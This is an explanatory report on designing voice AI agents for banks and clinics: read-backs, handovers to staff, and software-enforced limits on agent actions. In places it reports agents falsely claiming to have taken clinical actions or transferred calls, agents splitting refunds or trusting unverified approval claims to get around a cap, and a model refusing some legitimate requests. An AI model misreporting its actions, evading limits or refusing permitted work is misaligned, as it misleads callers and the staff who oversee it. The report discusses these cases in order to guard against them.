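Li and colleagues also built a separate memory called ACT-Mem. When the user says something that might be a fact, ACT-Mem multiplies four estimates: the probabilities that she is addressing the agent, that she has finished her point, and that the fact is new or changed, and its own confidence. It stores the fact if the product is at least 0.35. With estimates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.45, so it stores the fact. If she has only said "make it four hundred and", the second estimate might drop to 0.6 and the product to 0.30, so ACT-Mem doesn't store it. When a new value replaces an old one, ACT-Mem marks the old one as superseded,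 keeps it for auditors and gives the voice model only the new one.

This is a sensible way to store corrections, but the results were weak. Accuracy on the latest values rose from 4.1% to 8.7% in 219 sessions but fell from 3.9% to 2.9% in sessions with interruptions. A bank should not rely on a voice model's memory for an amount or a payee. It can keep each detail in a field outside the model, number the versions as Jarvis does for tasks, and have both the payment software and the agent's read-back use the current version.

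### Why an email address is so hard

Callers most often need to correct names, codes and addresses, where one wrong character makes the whole entry wrong. If an agent gets each character right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get a 20-character email address entirely right about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To get 95% of such addresses right, it would need about 99.7% accuracy per character. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual figures will differ.

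Telephone lines make this harder. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) found that five commercial voice models misheard about one in six of the credentials that simulated callers gave over a telephone channel to prove their identity. The best model, GPT-Realtime-2.1, misheard 10.4%.

Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, tested whether agents notice and repair such errors. In each of 200 tasks, an agent calls someone to get details missing from a record and must enter each one exactly. There are ten kinds of detail, including names, dates, email addresses and medications. The simulated person is very cooperative, spelling accurately when asked and correcting faulty read-backs. Each task ran under ordinary conditions, with heavy noise, and with interruptions and other disruptive speech. A text agent completed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty is in hearing and repair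 rather than in understanding the task.

Four configurations of OpenAI, Google and xAI voice models got between 14% and 41% of tasks right under all three conditions. Across the four, the rate was 60% for dates and 47% for phone numbers, but 8% for email addresses and 2% for medications. The agents had no list of medications to check against, and would probably do better if a clinic supplied one.

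Only 24% to 37% of the wrong values that the agents checked ended up correct. When an agent neither read the value back nor asked for a spelling, 10% of wrong values ended up correct. The share was 26% when the agent only read the value back, 24% when it only asked for a spelling, and 35% when it did both. The agents chose when to check, so these figures do not prove that checking caused the difference. An agent that got 67% of email addresses right at first and then repaired 35% of the rest would still have more than a fifth of them wrong.

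Some callers will need misunderstandings repaired more often than others. Each system's success was 15 to 28 points lower with the voice it understood worst than with the voice it understood best, yet no system checked more often with its worst voice. An operator should therefore set the rules for checking rather than leave them to the agent's judgment.

### Ways to confirm a detail

| Method | What happens | Main costs |
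|---|---|---|
| Explicit read-back | The agent repeats the value and waits for a "yes" | Takes time, and callers may agree out of habit |
| Implicit confirmation | The agent puts the value into its next question: "Which account should the $460 come from?" | The caller has to interrupt if it is wrong |
| Spelling | The caller or agent gives one character at a time, with code words such as "M for Mike" | Slow, and hard for callers who stammer or are unsure of the alphabet |
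| Keypad | The caller types the digits | Impractical for letters, and some callers cannot use it |
| Text message | The caller reads the value on her phone and approves it | Needs a working mobile number, takes longer, and may look like fraud |

Implicit confirmation is the quickest method and suits details that are easy to change later, but a payment still needs an explicit "yes". It works only if the caller can interrupt to object, so an agent that misses one interruption in five will also miss about one in five of these objections.

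An explicit read-back can also mislead the caller. "Jon" and "John" sound the same, and "m" and "n" are easy to confuse on the telephone, so the agent should also spell out names and addresses. The agent may also say something different from the stored value. Ray and Barres found clear mismatches between the intended words and the audio in 2% to 4% of the agents' utterances. A caller could then approve an amount different from the one the bank stored. A text message avoids this if software fills it in directly from the stored record.

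In the same study, a stricter prompt required the agents to ask, spell or read back, correct, confirm and only then submit. This raised success under ordinary conditions by 15 to 37 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. That is roughly one to three minutes of extra call time per additional correct record, probably less than a customer would spend calling back about a wrong one. Even so, the agents got only 37% to 54% of tasks right under all three conditions.

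Software can check some details without the caller. When a workflow validated each detail and let the agent try again, success on tasks with several details rose from 64% to 82%. A bank can do this when it has something to check against, such as the check digits in many account numbers. A new email address has no check digits, so the bank could send a link to it and use the address only after the customer responds.

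### Correcting an error that the bank has already saved

Suppose the agent saves an "n" in a customer's email address where she said "m", and she finds out a week later when a statement fails to arrive. Amending her account is only part of the repair, because the software may accept the change without passing it to the system that sends statements. The process that Xu and colleagues call "agency closure" also applies to corrections: the system carries out an authorized action, checks the resulting state against the intended one, recovers or compensates if they differ, and tells the user the outcome.

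First, the bank has to find out what it did with the wrong address. It cannot take back a statement that went to a stranger, and it may have to treat this as a data breach. If the error was in a payment, it has to try a refund or another remedy. It then has to correct the account and every copy of the wrong information, including in call summaries that the next agent will read. Finally, it should tell the customer what was wrong, what it has changed and what it could not undo. It should not send this message only to the new address, in case that is also wrong.

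Easy correction also helps fraudsters, who can take over an account by "correcting" its phone number or email address. A bank should check a caller's identity more strictly before changing contact details than before correcting the amount of a payment still under discussion. It should also send notice of any change in contact details to the old number or email address.

In the EU, Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives customers the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. The organization normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex or numerous requests. While it checks a disputed entry, the customer can have use of that entry restricted. The organization must also pass the correction on to anyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The regulation does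 not require a written request, so a customer who tells a voice agent "that's not my address" may already have made a request. If the agent ends the call without logging it, the organization could be in breach.

The right lets a customer correct data but not recover money. If the agent misheard $460 and sent $480, the entry showing that $480 left the account is accurate, and the customer has to rely on payment law or her contract to recover the $20. The right also doesn't necessarily oblige the bank to rewrite the transcript. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which an organization collected the data, so a candidate cannot use the right to correct wrong answers afterwards. By analogy, a bank could keep a faulty transcript as evidence of what the agent worked from, provided it marks the error and nobody uses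 the wrong value again.

US rights are narrower. California lets consumers ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information, but it exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, including much of what a bank holds. Patients have a separate federal right to ask a provider to amend their health records, and the provider generally has 60 days to act.

The experiments described above all end with the call or earlier, so they do not measure whether a correction lasts until the next call. An operator can test this by correcting a detail, such as an address, then calling again the next day to ask what the bank has on file. The tester should also check every system that holds a copy, because the agent may give the right address while statements still go to the old one.

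## When should a call pass to a person, and what makes the handover work?

Read-backs do not resolve every problem. If the agent still has a customer's payment amount wrong after she has corrected it twice, she needs to speak to a person. The bank's software then has to recognize this, find somebody who is free and pass on what has happened so far.

### What should trigger a handover

| Trigger | How software can detect it | A likely error |
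|---|---|---|
| The caller asks for a person | A key press, or words such as "agent" or "a real person" | The agent offers to try once more |
| Repeated failure | A count of failed questions and rejected read-backs | The count restarts when the subject changes |
| The agent cannot confirm the caller's identity | Failed security checks | The agent misheard a genuine customer |
| The request exceeds the agent's authority | The payment or booking software refuses the tool call | The agent says that nobody can do it |
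| Signs of a medical emergency or suicide risk | A classifier that checks everything the caller says | The caller plays the symptom down |
| Signs of fraud or vulnerability | A classifier, plus account data such as a new payee and an unusual sum | A fraudster has coached the caller to give reassuring answers |

A caller who asks for a person should not have to give a reason. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) describes a Florida practice where an AI agent answers the telephone. Callers could ask for a person at any point, and the practice honored these requests without restriction.

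Fixed rules are more useful for detecting repeated failure, because a language model may keep retrying instead of escalating. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that counts failed clarifications and requests for a person, then applies set rules to decide whether to escalate. If a bank also used such rules for direct requests, a customer could have to ask twice. The system also resets its counts when the subject changes, so with a limit of three, two failures on a caller's address and two on her payment would not reach the limit.

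Systems also differ in what they do when they cannot understand an answer. In *Conversational artificial intelligence HeAlth supporT in Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management (CHAT-AF-S)*, an Australian trial of automated calls to people with a heart rhythm disorder, the software moves on to the next question after two attempts. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes Dora, a voice agent that calls patients after cataract surgery and flags them for a clinician if it still lacks information about a symptom. Moving on is fine for a satisfaction rating, but an unanswered question about a symptom or a payment should be a reason to escalate.

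Identity checks will send many genuine customers to staff. The commercial models in the DUPLEXWORLD test misheard one credential in six. At that rate, an agent would fail about 3% of genuine callers twice in a row if its errors were independent. The real share is probably higher, because an agent that mishears a caller once is likely to mishear them again. Staff should run their own check on callers who fail, since a fraudster may fail on purpose to reach someone easier to persuade.

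When a request exceeds the agent's authority, the agent should say so and record why. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that the agent formally abstain and declare a reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, and that the software then open an escalation. Managers can then count how often each reason occurs. Frequent abstentions may mean the agent lacks a tool or a policy is unclear, and the bank can fix either.

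The protocol also lets an agent ask a colleague a question without transferring the call. If a customer has two orders and mentions canceling only one, the agent can ask the colleague which one she means, offer a set of answers and continue after the reply. If nobody responds in time, the agent uses a default answer, which for a payment should be to leave the money where it is.

For ordinary uncertainty, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of staff time. An agent should escalate if

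*p* × *C*ₑ > *C*ₛ

where *p* is the probability that its decision is wrong, *C*ₑ is the cost of the error and *C*ₛ is the cost of involving a person. If an error costs $200 and a staff call costs $8, the agent should escalate whenever *p* exceeds 4%. An overconfident model might estimate 2% when the true figure is 10%. It would then keep the call, saving $8 at an expected cost of $20. Because models differ in how well they estimate their own accuracy, an operator has to measure this again each time it changes the model.

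### Screening for a rare emergency

Detecting an emergency resembles medical screening. *Sensitivity* is the share of emergency calls that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of other calls that it does not flag.

Suppose a group of clinics takes 10,000 calls a day, of which ten are emergencies, and its emergency detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector flags nine of the ten emergencies. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990 calls, or about 500, so staff check about 55 false alarms for each emergency found. If a check takes two minutes, those false alarms take nearly two hours of staff time, which is worth it to catch a stroke.

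A stricter setting might raise specificity to 99% and lower sensitivity to 70%. The clinics would save about 400 checks a day, or 13 staff-hours, but miss three emergencies instead of one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that underrating a case's urgency may delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while overrating it mainly adds to the use of health services. Still, a nurse who has just checked 50 false alarms may check the next alarm less carefully, so a very cautious detector could also lead to missed emergencies.

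Vendors often report precision, the share of flagged calls that needed a handover, instead of specificity. Precision depends heavily on how common such calls are. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-chat agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments for NatWest, a British bank. A separate component checks for signs of vulnerability and other reasons to end the automated chat. In the bank's own tests, that component's precision and recall (another word for sensitivity) both exceeded 90%.

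If half of the test conversations needed a handover, 90% on both measures would mean that the component wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not. On a line where only one call in 1,000 needed a handover, the same component's precision would be below 1%. A buyer should therefore ask for the sensitivity and specificity, and apply them to the share of calls on its own line that need a handover.

General-purpose models underestimate some emergencies even when they receive the symptoms in writing. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models' advice with urgency levels the researchers had set beforehand. Among 50 high-risk respiratory cases, the number rated as less urgent than they were was four for ChatGPT-5.5, eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and eleven for Grok 4.1. A voice agent also has to hear the symptoms correctly.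 In a cascade, the language model receives a transcript, which may omit the caller's wheezing.

### What happens during a transfer

In a *cold transfer*, the agent sends the call to another number or queue and leaves the call. In a *warm transfer*, it stays on the line until somebody has answered and received the details. A cold transfer is simpler, but if nobody picks up, the caller has to start again. Calls with a pending payment or a possible emergency need a warm transfer.

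*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things that an agent should hand over. In the bank call, they might look like this:

| Item | What the colleague sees |
|---|---|
| The original request, word for word | "Pay $480 to my landlord" |
| Progress and current state | She then asked for $460. The $480 payment is on hold, and no money has left her account |
| Reason for the handover | The agent got the new amount wrong twice |
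| What the colleague needs to continue | The payment's identifier, the time the hold expires and the identity check she passed |
| Suggested next step, marked as a suggestion | Cancel the $480 payment and set up one for $460 |

A language model can write the summary, but the payment status should come directly from the payment software. Otherwise the colleague might repeat the agent's mistake with more authority.

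Responsibility also has to pass at a definite moment. When staff change shifts under CHAP, the person taking over has to accept the tasks before the software reassigns them. A bank could apply the same rule to calls, so that the agent's software remains responsible for the held payment until a named colleague accepts the handover.

If nobody is free, the agent should say so, estimate the wait and offer a callback. It should also protect the caller in the meantime, which for the bank customer means extending the hold on her payment until somebody has spoken to her. The agent should connect a caller with chest pain to the emergency services instead of placing her in a queue. If it cannot connect her, it should tell her to call them immediately.

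For a callback, the agent has to confirm the number, promise a time and save the same notes it would pass on in a live transfer. It should also give the customer a reference that the bank will quote when it calls back, because a fraudster could also call about a payment and claim to be the bank.

### When the agent only says it has transferred the call

An agent may tell a caller that it is connecting her when it is not, sometimes because of the telephone software. In SIP, the protocol behind most internet telephony, one system requests a transfer by sending another a REFER message. The first reply confirms only that the other system has accepted the request, and later notifications report whether the new call connected. If the agent announces "You're through to a colleague" after the first reply, the caller may hear only silence.

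The model may also say it has transferred a call when it hasn't. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, some agents claimed to have taken clinical actions without making the corresponding tool calls. Some also left out crisis resources when a patient needed them. A patient who believes a nurse has her message may wait at home when she should seek help.

Tests that check only the agent's words can miss a failed handover. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into programs, sensibly separates whether a conversation called for a person from whether the agent's last reply connected the customer to one. Giving out a telephone number does not count as a connection, so NatWest's agent would fail if it only gave a customer the number of a specialist team. But an agent that wrote "I'm transferring you now" and did nothing would pass, because the check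 covers only the text of the reply.

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 reports, counts advice to seek care as a handover only if the system also routes the case or starts a transfer. An operator should go further and count a transfer as complete only when the telephone system records that a person answered. Software, not the model, should play the connection announcement and return the caller to the agent if the connection fails.

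### Why early handovers work better

The best evidence on timing comes from text chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent on the simpler ones. The researchers compared 11,069 chats that the AI agent handled first with similar chats that people handled from the start.

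| How the handover began | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software judged the problem too hard for the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
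| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Staff could rescue a chat when the AI agent lacked the ability to solve the problem. They did much worse when software called them in because the customer was frustrated, which usually happened late in the chat. In those cases, staff replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that staff saw little chance of rescuing the chat and gave up.

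The comparison between types of handover was not randomized, so some of the frustrated customers might have been just as unhappy if a person had handled the call from the start. Even so, an operator has good reason to trigger a handover after failed attempts rather than wait for anger, because a customer who has corrected the same amount twice may still be polite.

### What the health-care studies measured

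Wanten and colleagues tested the Dutch version of Dora on 105 patients at a hospital in Maastricht. A week after surgery, Dora called the patients, and clinicians who did not know its results called most of them separately. Among the 87 patients in this comparison, the clinicians found one who needed a change in care. Dora flagged that patient, along with 50 others. Its sensitivity was 100%, but with only one true case the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 100%. Its specificity was 42%.

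Most of these false alarms probably did not come from mishearing. Clinicians who listened to recordings of Dora's calls themselves flagged 44 of 100 patients. Dora asked about symptoms and applied cautious rules, whereas a clinician on the telephone could ask a follow-up question and rule out a problem. Improving the follow-up questions might therefore cut false alarms more than improving the speech recognizer.

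Asking again can also do harm. Two patients told Dora they had new floaters, specks that drift across the vision, but the software did not capture their answers. When it repeated the question, both said no, and Dora recorded no floaters. A system that fails to understand a possible symptom should keep the first answer for a person to review.

Four weeks after surgery, Dora missed four of 98 patients whose care changed after a hospital examination. Three had no symptoms, only inflammation visible through a microscope, and the fourth had double vision from a problem in the other eye. Clinicians who reviewed the calls missed them too, so no escalation rule based on the conversation would have helped. The study excluded people with significant hearing or cognitive impairments. Some of its authors work for Ufonia, which makes Dora.

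*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* gives better figures from an earlier British study of Dora, with 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity. That study compared Dora with an ophthalmologist who supervised the same calls. Wanten and colleagues note that the figures do not count ten patients whom both Dora and the ophthalmologist discharged, but whose care then changed at a hospital visit.

A larger trial in an outpatient reception measured how often an agent failed to alert a nurse when it should have. El Arab and colleagues report that it randomized 2,185 patients to either an audio chatbot with nurse support or nurses alone. When the software flagged an answer as uncertain, a nurse immediately reviewed or changed it. A later review found 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers, six of which the software had not flagged. Patients were more satisfied with the chatbot and nurse together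 than with nurses alone, but the trial did not track health outcomes.

Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, used a voice agent named Sofiya to prepare patients for cardiac catheterization, a procedure in which doctors guide a thin tube to the heart. Sofiya made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients over six months, according to *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls*. It could not give medication advice and referred such questions to nurses. About a third of the calls led to a nurse callback under the hospital's protocol, and in the second three months, only 42.6% of calls needed no callback. In the first three months, Sofiya gave one patient a wrong callback number.

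A nurse reviewed every call before the report entered the patient's record and could catch a missed symptom before the procedure. The results are therefore reassuring about the agent and nurse together, but not about the agent alone. The estimated time saving is also uncertain. El Arab and colleagues explain that the study inferred 8.9 minutes of nursing time per patient from the times at which nurses signed reports, ignoring gaps of 40 minutes or more. It then compared this figure with the nurses' own estimate of 20 minutes for the old method. Becker's Hospital Review's *Meet Sofiya, Mount Sinai's latest AI assistant* presents the study's lead author, Annapoorna Kini, as a developer of the agent.

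The Florida neurology practice told its agent to escalate suspected emergencies immediately. Espinosa and colleagues, who work there, evaluated the backlog of messages, staffing, referrals and costs. The backlog fell from more than 500 messages to fewer than ten. The smaller backlog should help patients with urgent symptoms, who had previously waited in the same queue as everyone else. But none of these measures would show whether the agent had treated a caller's seizure as a scheduling request.

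Companies have run much larger tests with people playing patients. In *Evaluating a Medical-Grade Voice AI for Patient and Caregiver Guidance*, nearly 1,000 US nurses took this role in more than 20,000 conversations. Such tests can cover emergencies that are rare in real calls, but nurses know which symptoms matter and may describe them more clearly than frightened patients would. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* advertises more than 200 million real interactions and live handovers to nurses, but the number of interactions does not show how many callers needed a nurse and never reached one.

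### The reward for not escalating

Many call centers judge an agent by its containment rate, the share of calls that end without a transfer to a person. This rate includes callers who hang up in frustration. McKinsey's *When AI voice agents struggle* warns that an agent managed this way will keep trying to resolve calls that it should transfer, which leads to more repeat calls and lower satisfaction. A team can cause this unintentionally, because adjusting the agent's instructions and thresholds until containment rises tends to remove justified handovers along with needless ones.

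Suppose a bank's agent hands over 800 of 10,000 calls and contains the other 9,200, and 5% of the contained callers call again about the same problem. The bank then sets the agent to escalate less often. Of another 10,000 calls, it hands over only 400, but 12% of the contained callers call again. Containment has risen from 92% to 96%, but repeat calls have risen by 692, from 460 to 1,152.

Pricing can create the same incentive. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This protects buyers from paying for the agent's failures, but the vendor also earns nothing when its agent correctly hands over an emergency. A contract could avoid this by paying for justified handovers as well as solved problems.

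The time a caller waits for a person is harder to misrepresent. Operators should measure it from when the caller first asks until a person speaks to her, and should include callers who give up. They should publish the longest waits as well as the average, because a short average can hide a few hour-long waits.

Repeat contacts show whether calls that stay with the AI agent solve the customer's problem, but the rate needs a comparison. In the Taobao data, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, so a high rate is not proof on its own that the AI agent failed. Repeat contacts also don't capture satisfaction. Customers whose chats stayed with the AI agent came back no more often than similar customers served by people, but they rated the service 0.86 points lower.

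Neither measure will detect cases where a caller needed an ambulance and did not call back. To find such cases, reviewers have to listen to a random sample of the calls the agent handled without passing them to staff, and judge whether it should have escalated them. If they review only the calls that reached staff, they will find every false alarm but miss all the emergencies that the agent failed to escalate.

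### How many people the handovers need

If a line takes 10,000 calls a day and escalates 8%, staff receive 800 calls. At ten minutes each, these take about 133 staff-hours. Someone who spends six hours of a shift on calls can handle 36, so the line needs at least 23 people a day.

It needs more people in practice because calls arrive unevenly. Suppose 12% of the day's handovers, or 96 calls, arrive in the busiest hour. Handling them takes 16 hours of work, so 16 people would work without a break and the queue would keep growing. Under the standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, 17 people would give an average wait of more than seven minutes. With 20 people, the average would fall to about 40 seconds. A manager who cuts three of those 20 because they seem idle could make callers wait more than ten times as long.

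The 8% and the ten minutes are both assumptions that an operator should check. An emergency detector with 95% specificity would by itself flag about 5% of all calls. If a third of calls needed a nurse, as at Mount Sinai, and each took ten minutes, the same line would need about 556 staff-hours. The calls that reach staff also get harder on average once the agent has taken the easy ones. At 14 minutes each, the 800 handovers would take 187 staff-hours.

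### Whether staff can still solve the hard cases

An operator can dedicate some staff to supervising the agent and taking its escalated calls, or have all staff combine this work with ordinary calls. Wang and colleagues argue that specialists might notice trouble earlier and step in more willingly. But they might lose their knowledge of customers' everyday problems, and dealing with one frustrated customer after another could exhaust them. These predictions are reasonable, but the experiment did not test a specialist team.

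On Taobao, workers who supervised the AI agent also handled the chats it could not take, and this mix of work had one measured benefit. Customers in those chats rated these workers 0.09 points higher than customers rated workers without AI, and the chats were 1.8% shorter. The supervisors seem to have put the attention they saved into the harder chats.

A bank should probably keep giving its staff some routine calls, even though the agent could answer them more cheaply. New employees need easy cases to learn from, and experienced ones need to know what a normal payment looks like to recognize a strange one. Staff who take calls regularly can also take over if the agent fails.

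Pay also affects how much effort workers put into a chat after a handover. Alibaba paid workers by volume for chats that the AI agent could handle and offered a quality bonus for the others, so a worker had little financial reason to spend twenty minutes repairing an angry customer's chat. Pay cannot explain the whole difference in effort, because the same workers tried harder when the AI agent had handed over a technical problem. Still, an operator that wants staff to solve difficult cases should not pay them by the number they close.

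The colleague who takes the bank call should have the authority, as well as the skill, to cancel the held payment, set up the new one and refund a fee that the agent wrongly said did not exist. The bank can count how often staff have to transfer a customer a second time, and use the reasons to work out which powers staff lack.

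## How can an agent's words and actions be limited?

A bank may let an employee who takes over a call refund a fee, but not let the voice agent do so. It can limit the agent in two ways. An *instructed limit* is a sentence in the model's prompt. An *enforced limit* is a check in other software that blocks the action whatever the model generates.

Limits are easier to write as instructions in a prompt. Ray and colleagues' τ-Voice prompt for a retail agent contains the store's rules on what the agent may do and when, with words such as "ALWAYS" in capitals. Capitals may make a model more likely to comply, but they cannot block a tool call that breaks the rules.

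### One refund cap, written twice

Suppose a bank allows its agent to refund each customer up to $200 in fees a month, and writes in its prompt, "Never refund more than $200." A customer asks for $350 and says a branch manager has already approved it. The model may act on that claim and refund the full amount. Or it may refund $200 and then $150, since neither refund alone exceeds $200.

Now suppose the payment system checks the cap. The agent sends a tool call with the customer, the fee and the amount. The payment system adds up her refunds for the month and refuses the new one if it would take the total above $200. The manager's approval makes no difference unless the bank's records contain it.

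The total also has to include refunds still in progress. If the agent requests $150 and gets no reply, only $50 should remain until the bank knows what happened. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that does this by recording a reservation before a tool runs and keeping it while the outcome is unknown.

A refusal should include the reason, so that the agent can explain it or offer a transfer. In tests with five Qwen models, telling the agent which rule it had broken reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, though that difference could be due to chance.

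Instructions have a large effect. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on typed requests designed to break policies such as amount caps. The model carried out a forbidden action in more than 98% of cases when it had not seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. With the policy, it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. A separate guard model, trained to check each tool call, let about 8% of the attempts through. A guard model is useful for rules that need interpretation, but a payment system can check whether $350 exceeds $200 without one.

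*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared an agent that had the policy in its prompt with the same agent behind an enforced gate. The gate cut the share of account or booking changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline figure without the gate falls to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of when a customer has confirmed a change. Some violations remained because the gate's rules, drafted by a language model, did not match the written policy exactly.

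### Which steps to lock

A fixed workflow puts enforced limits around a free conversation. For the refund, the bank might divide the work like this:

| Step | What software locks | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the caller | No account data until the check succeeds | How to ask, and when to request a spelling |
| Find the fee | Only this customer's fees are visible | Which fee she means |
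| Set the refund | Eligibility and amount | How to explain a refusal |
| Confirm | No refund until she accepts this fee and this amount | How to answer her questions |
| Pay | Once only, to the original account | Nothing |

The bank could also lock the order of the conversation, but that would reduce flexibility more. If the agent needs five details, a caller can give them in 120 different orders, and a strict script accepts only one. A better design lets her give them in any order and blocks the refund until the software has all five. Sankar and colleagues' rules can require that something happened earlier in the call, or that a condition has held ever since. For example, a bank could require that the caller passed the identity check and that the agent has not transferred the call since.

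Even this design fails callers whose situations nobody planned for. A customer whose phone was stolen cannot read out a code sent to it, however well she explains the problem. The workflow needs a way to transfer such callers to staff.

Enforcing a rule also enforces any mistake in it, without exception. One rule in Yu and colleagues' first draft required authentication before any action, which blocked the two lookup tools the agent needed to authenticate anyone. Another would have required the customer's approval to check a flight's status. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. The team also replayed rules against recorded conversations and found one that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant tool calls in successful runs. A bank can run the same test on its own past calls before switching on a new rule.

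Very tight permissions can prevent an agent from doing much of its legitimate work. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues allowed agents to read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changing a record, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

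### Why speech is harder to filter than actions

A system can finish checking an action before the action takes effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a typical check time of less than a millisecond for a similar gate, measured with 32 agents running at once. Speech is harder to check because the agent cannot take back words the caller has already heard, and holding them for a check makes the caller wait.

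Suppose a reply has four ten-word sentences. The model generates each in 0.3 seconds, and each takes four seconds to play. The bank can choose a fast filter that takes 0.25 seconds per check or a more thorough one that takes 1.5 seconds.

| | Wait before the first word (fast / careful) | Words heard if the first sentence is bad (fast / careful) |
|---|---|---|
| Play at once and check meanwhile | 0.1 s / 0.1 s | About 1 / about 4 |
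| Check each sentence before playing it | 0.55 s / 1.8 s | None |
| Check the whole reply first | 1.45 s / 2.7 s | None |

Checking each sentence before the agent speaks it prevents the agent from wrongly saying even something as short as "Your loan is approved." This delays only the start of the reply, because the software can check later sentences while the first one plays. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a sentence-by-sentence filter for text, reports an average of 16 pieces per reply and 36 milliseconds per check. Stopping for every check would add 576 milliseconds, while checking each piece as the model generates the next would add only 36.

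If the bank handles 10,000 calls a day with 20 replies each, checking the first sentence with the fast filter adds 0.45 seconds to each reply, or 25 hours of silence a day. If one reply in 1,000 starts with a bad sentence, a filter that catches them all stops 200 a day. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies, it interrupts about 2,000 of those. The bank could reasonably hold only sentences that contain a sum, a promise or advice for checking, and play others, such as "Which card is it?", at once.

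Sentence-by-sentence checks can miss a meaning that depends on what follows. For example, a check may approve "You can cancel at any time" when the next sentence discloses a $300 cancellation fee. If the caller interrupts between the two sentences, she hears only the first, which is misleading without the second.

Speech-to-speech models add another difficulty, because a text filter needs a transcript. Transcribing speech and then checking the text takes 250 to 320 milliseconds, according to *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which also warns that the transcript may turn "1000" into "100". Some voice models supply a transcript as they speak. The toolkit described in OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* checks this transcript every 100 characters by default, which "often" cuts off unsafe output before the user hears it. A hundred characters is about seven seconds of speech, so this works only if the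 transcript runs well ahead of the audio. Unsafe words near the start of a reply are the most likely to reach the user.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar mode that scans responses in the background. It adds no delay, but users may receive unsuitable content before the scan finishes, and the mode cannot mask sensitive information. A bank that wants to stop its agent from reading out full card numbers should therefore keep them out of the data the model receives.

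Text that looks harmless in writing can be offensive when read aloud. *Ottilie* (2026) reports that the developers of a virtual host for live shopping had this problem on their first night. Their filter checks everything viewers might hear, including viewers' own names. A bank's agent could have the same problem when it reads out a payment reference that a stranger typed.

### Wording that the caller must hear

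A lender may have to read out a loan's interest rate, fees and cancellation rights before the customer accepts. If the customer interrupts to ask what the monthly payment is, the system has to keep track of what she has not yet heard. The voice model's history is unreliable for this because it may include sentences that were never played, and OpenAI warns that interrupted replies do not keep a final transcript.

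The software that controls playback is in the best position to verify the disclosure:

1. Compliance staff approve the wording, and the lender stores it as a recording or fixed text.
2. The call software plays it directly, so that the model cannot paraphrase it.
3. The software marks a sentence as delivered only when the playback boundary has passed its end.
4. The loan system refuses to open the loan until the software has marked every sentence.

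Suppose the disclosure has six sentences of four seconds each and the customer interrupts with a question after 14 seconds. The software has marked three sentences as delivered, and the fourth is half played. The agent answers her question and the software restarts the fourth sentence, which leaves 12 seconds to play. If she then decides to borrow a different amount, the figures change and the software has to restart the disclosure from the beginning.

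It is better for a lender to block the loan until the disclosure is complete than to make the disclosure impossible to interrupt. Preventing interruptions would avoid the problems they cause, but a customer who has changed her mind would have to sit through the disclosure, and one who didn't catch the interest rate could not ask about it.

The customer may have missed a sentence that played, perhaps because of a passing truck, so the lender could also text her the wording. Lawyers would still have to decide whether a reading interrupted by a question satisfies a particular disclosure rule.

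### Who on the line may give orders

An identity check shows that somebody on the call knew the customer's details, but a different person may be speaking ten minutes later. Negi and colleagues point out that even identifying a speaker does not establish that the speaker is allowed to give commands. A daughter, for example, may call on her father's behalf with or without a power of attorney. A fraudster may also be sitting next to the customer. US guidance on elder fraud treats a second voice coaching the caller as a red flag, according to *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026).

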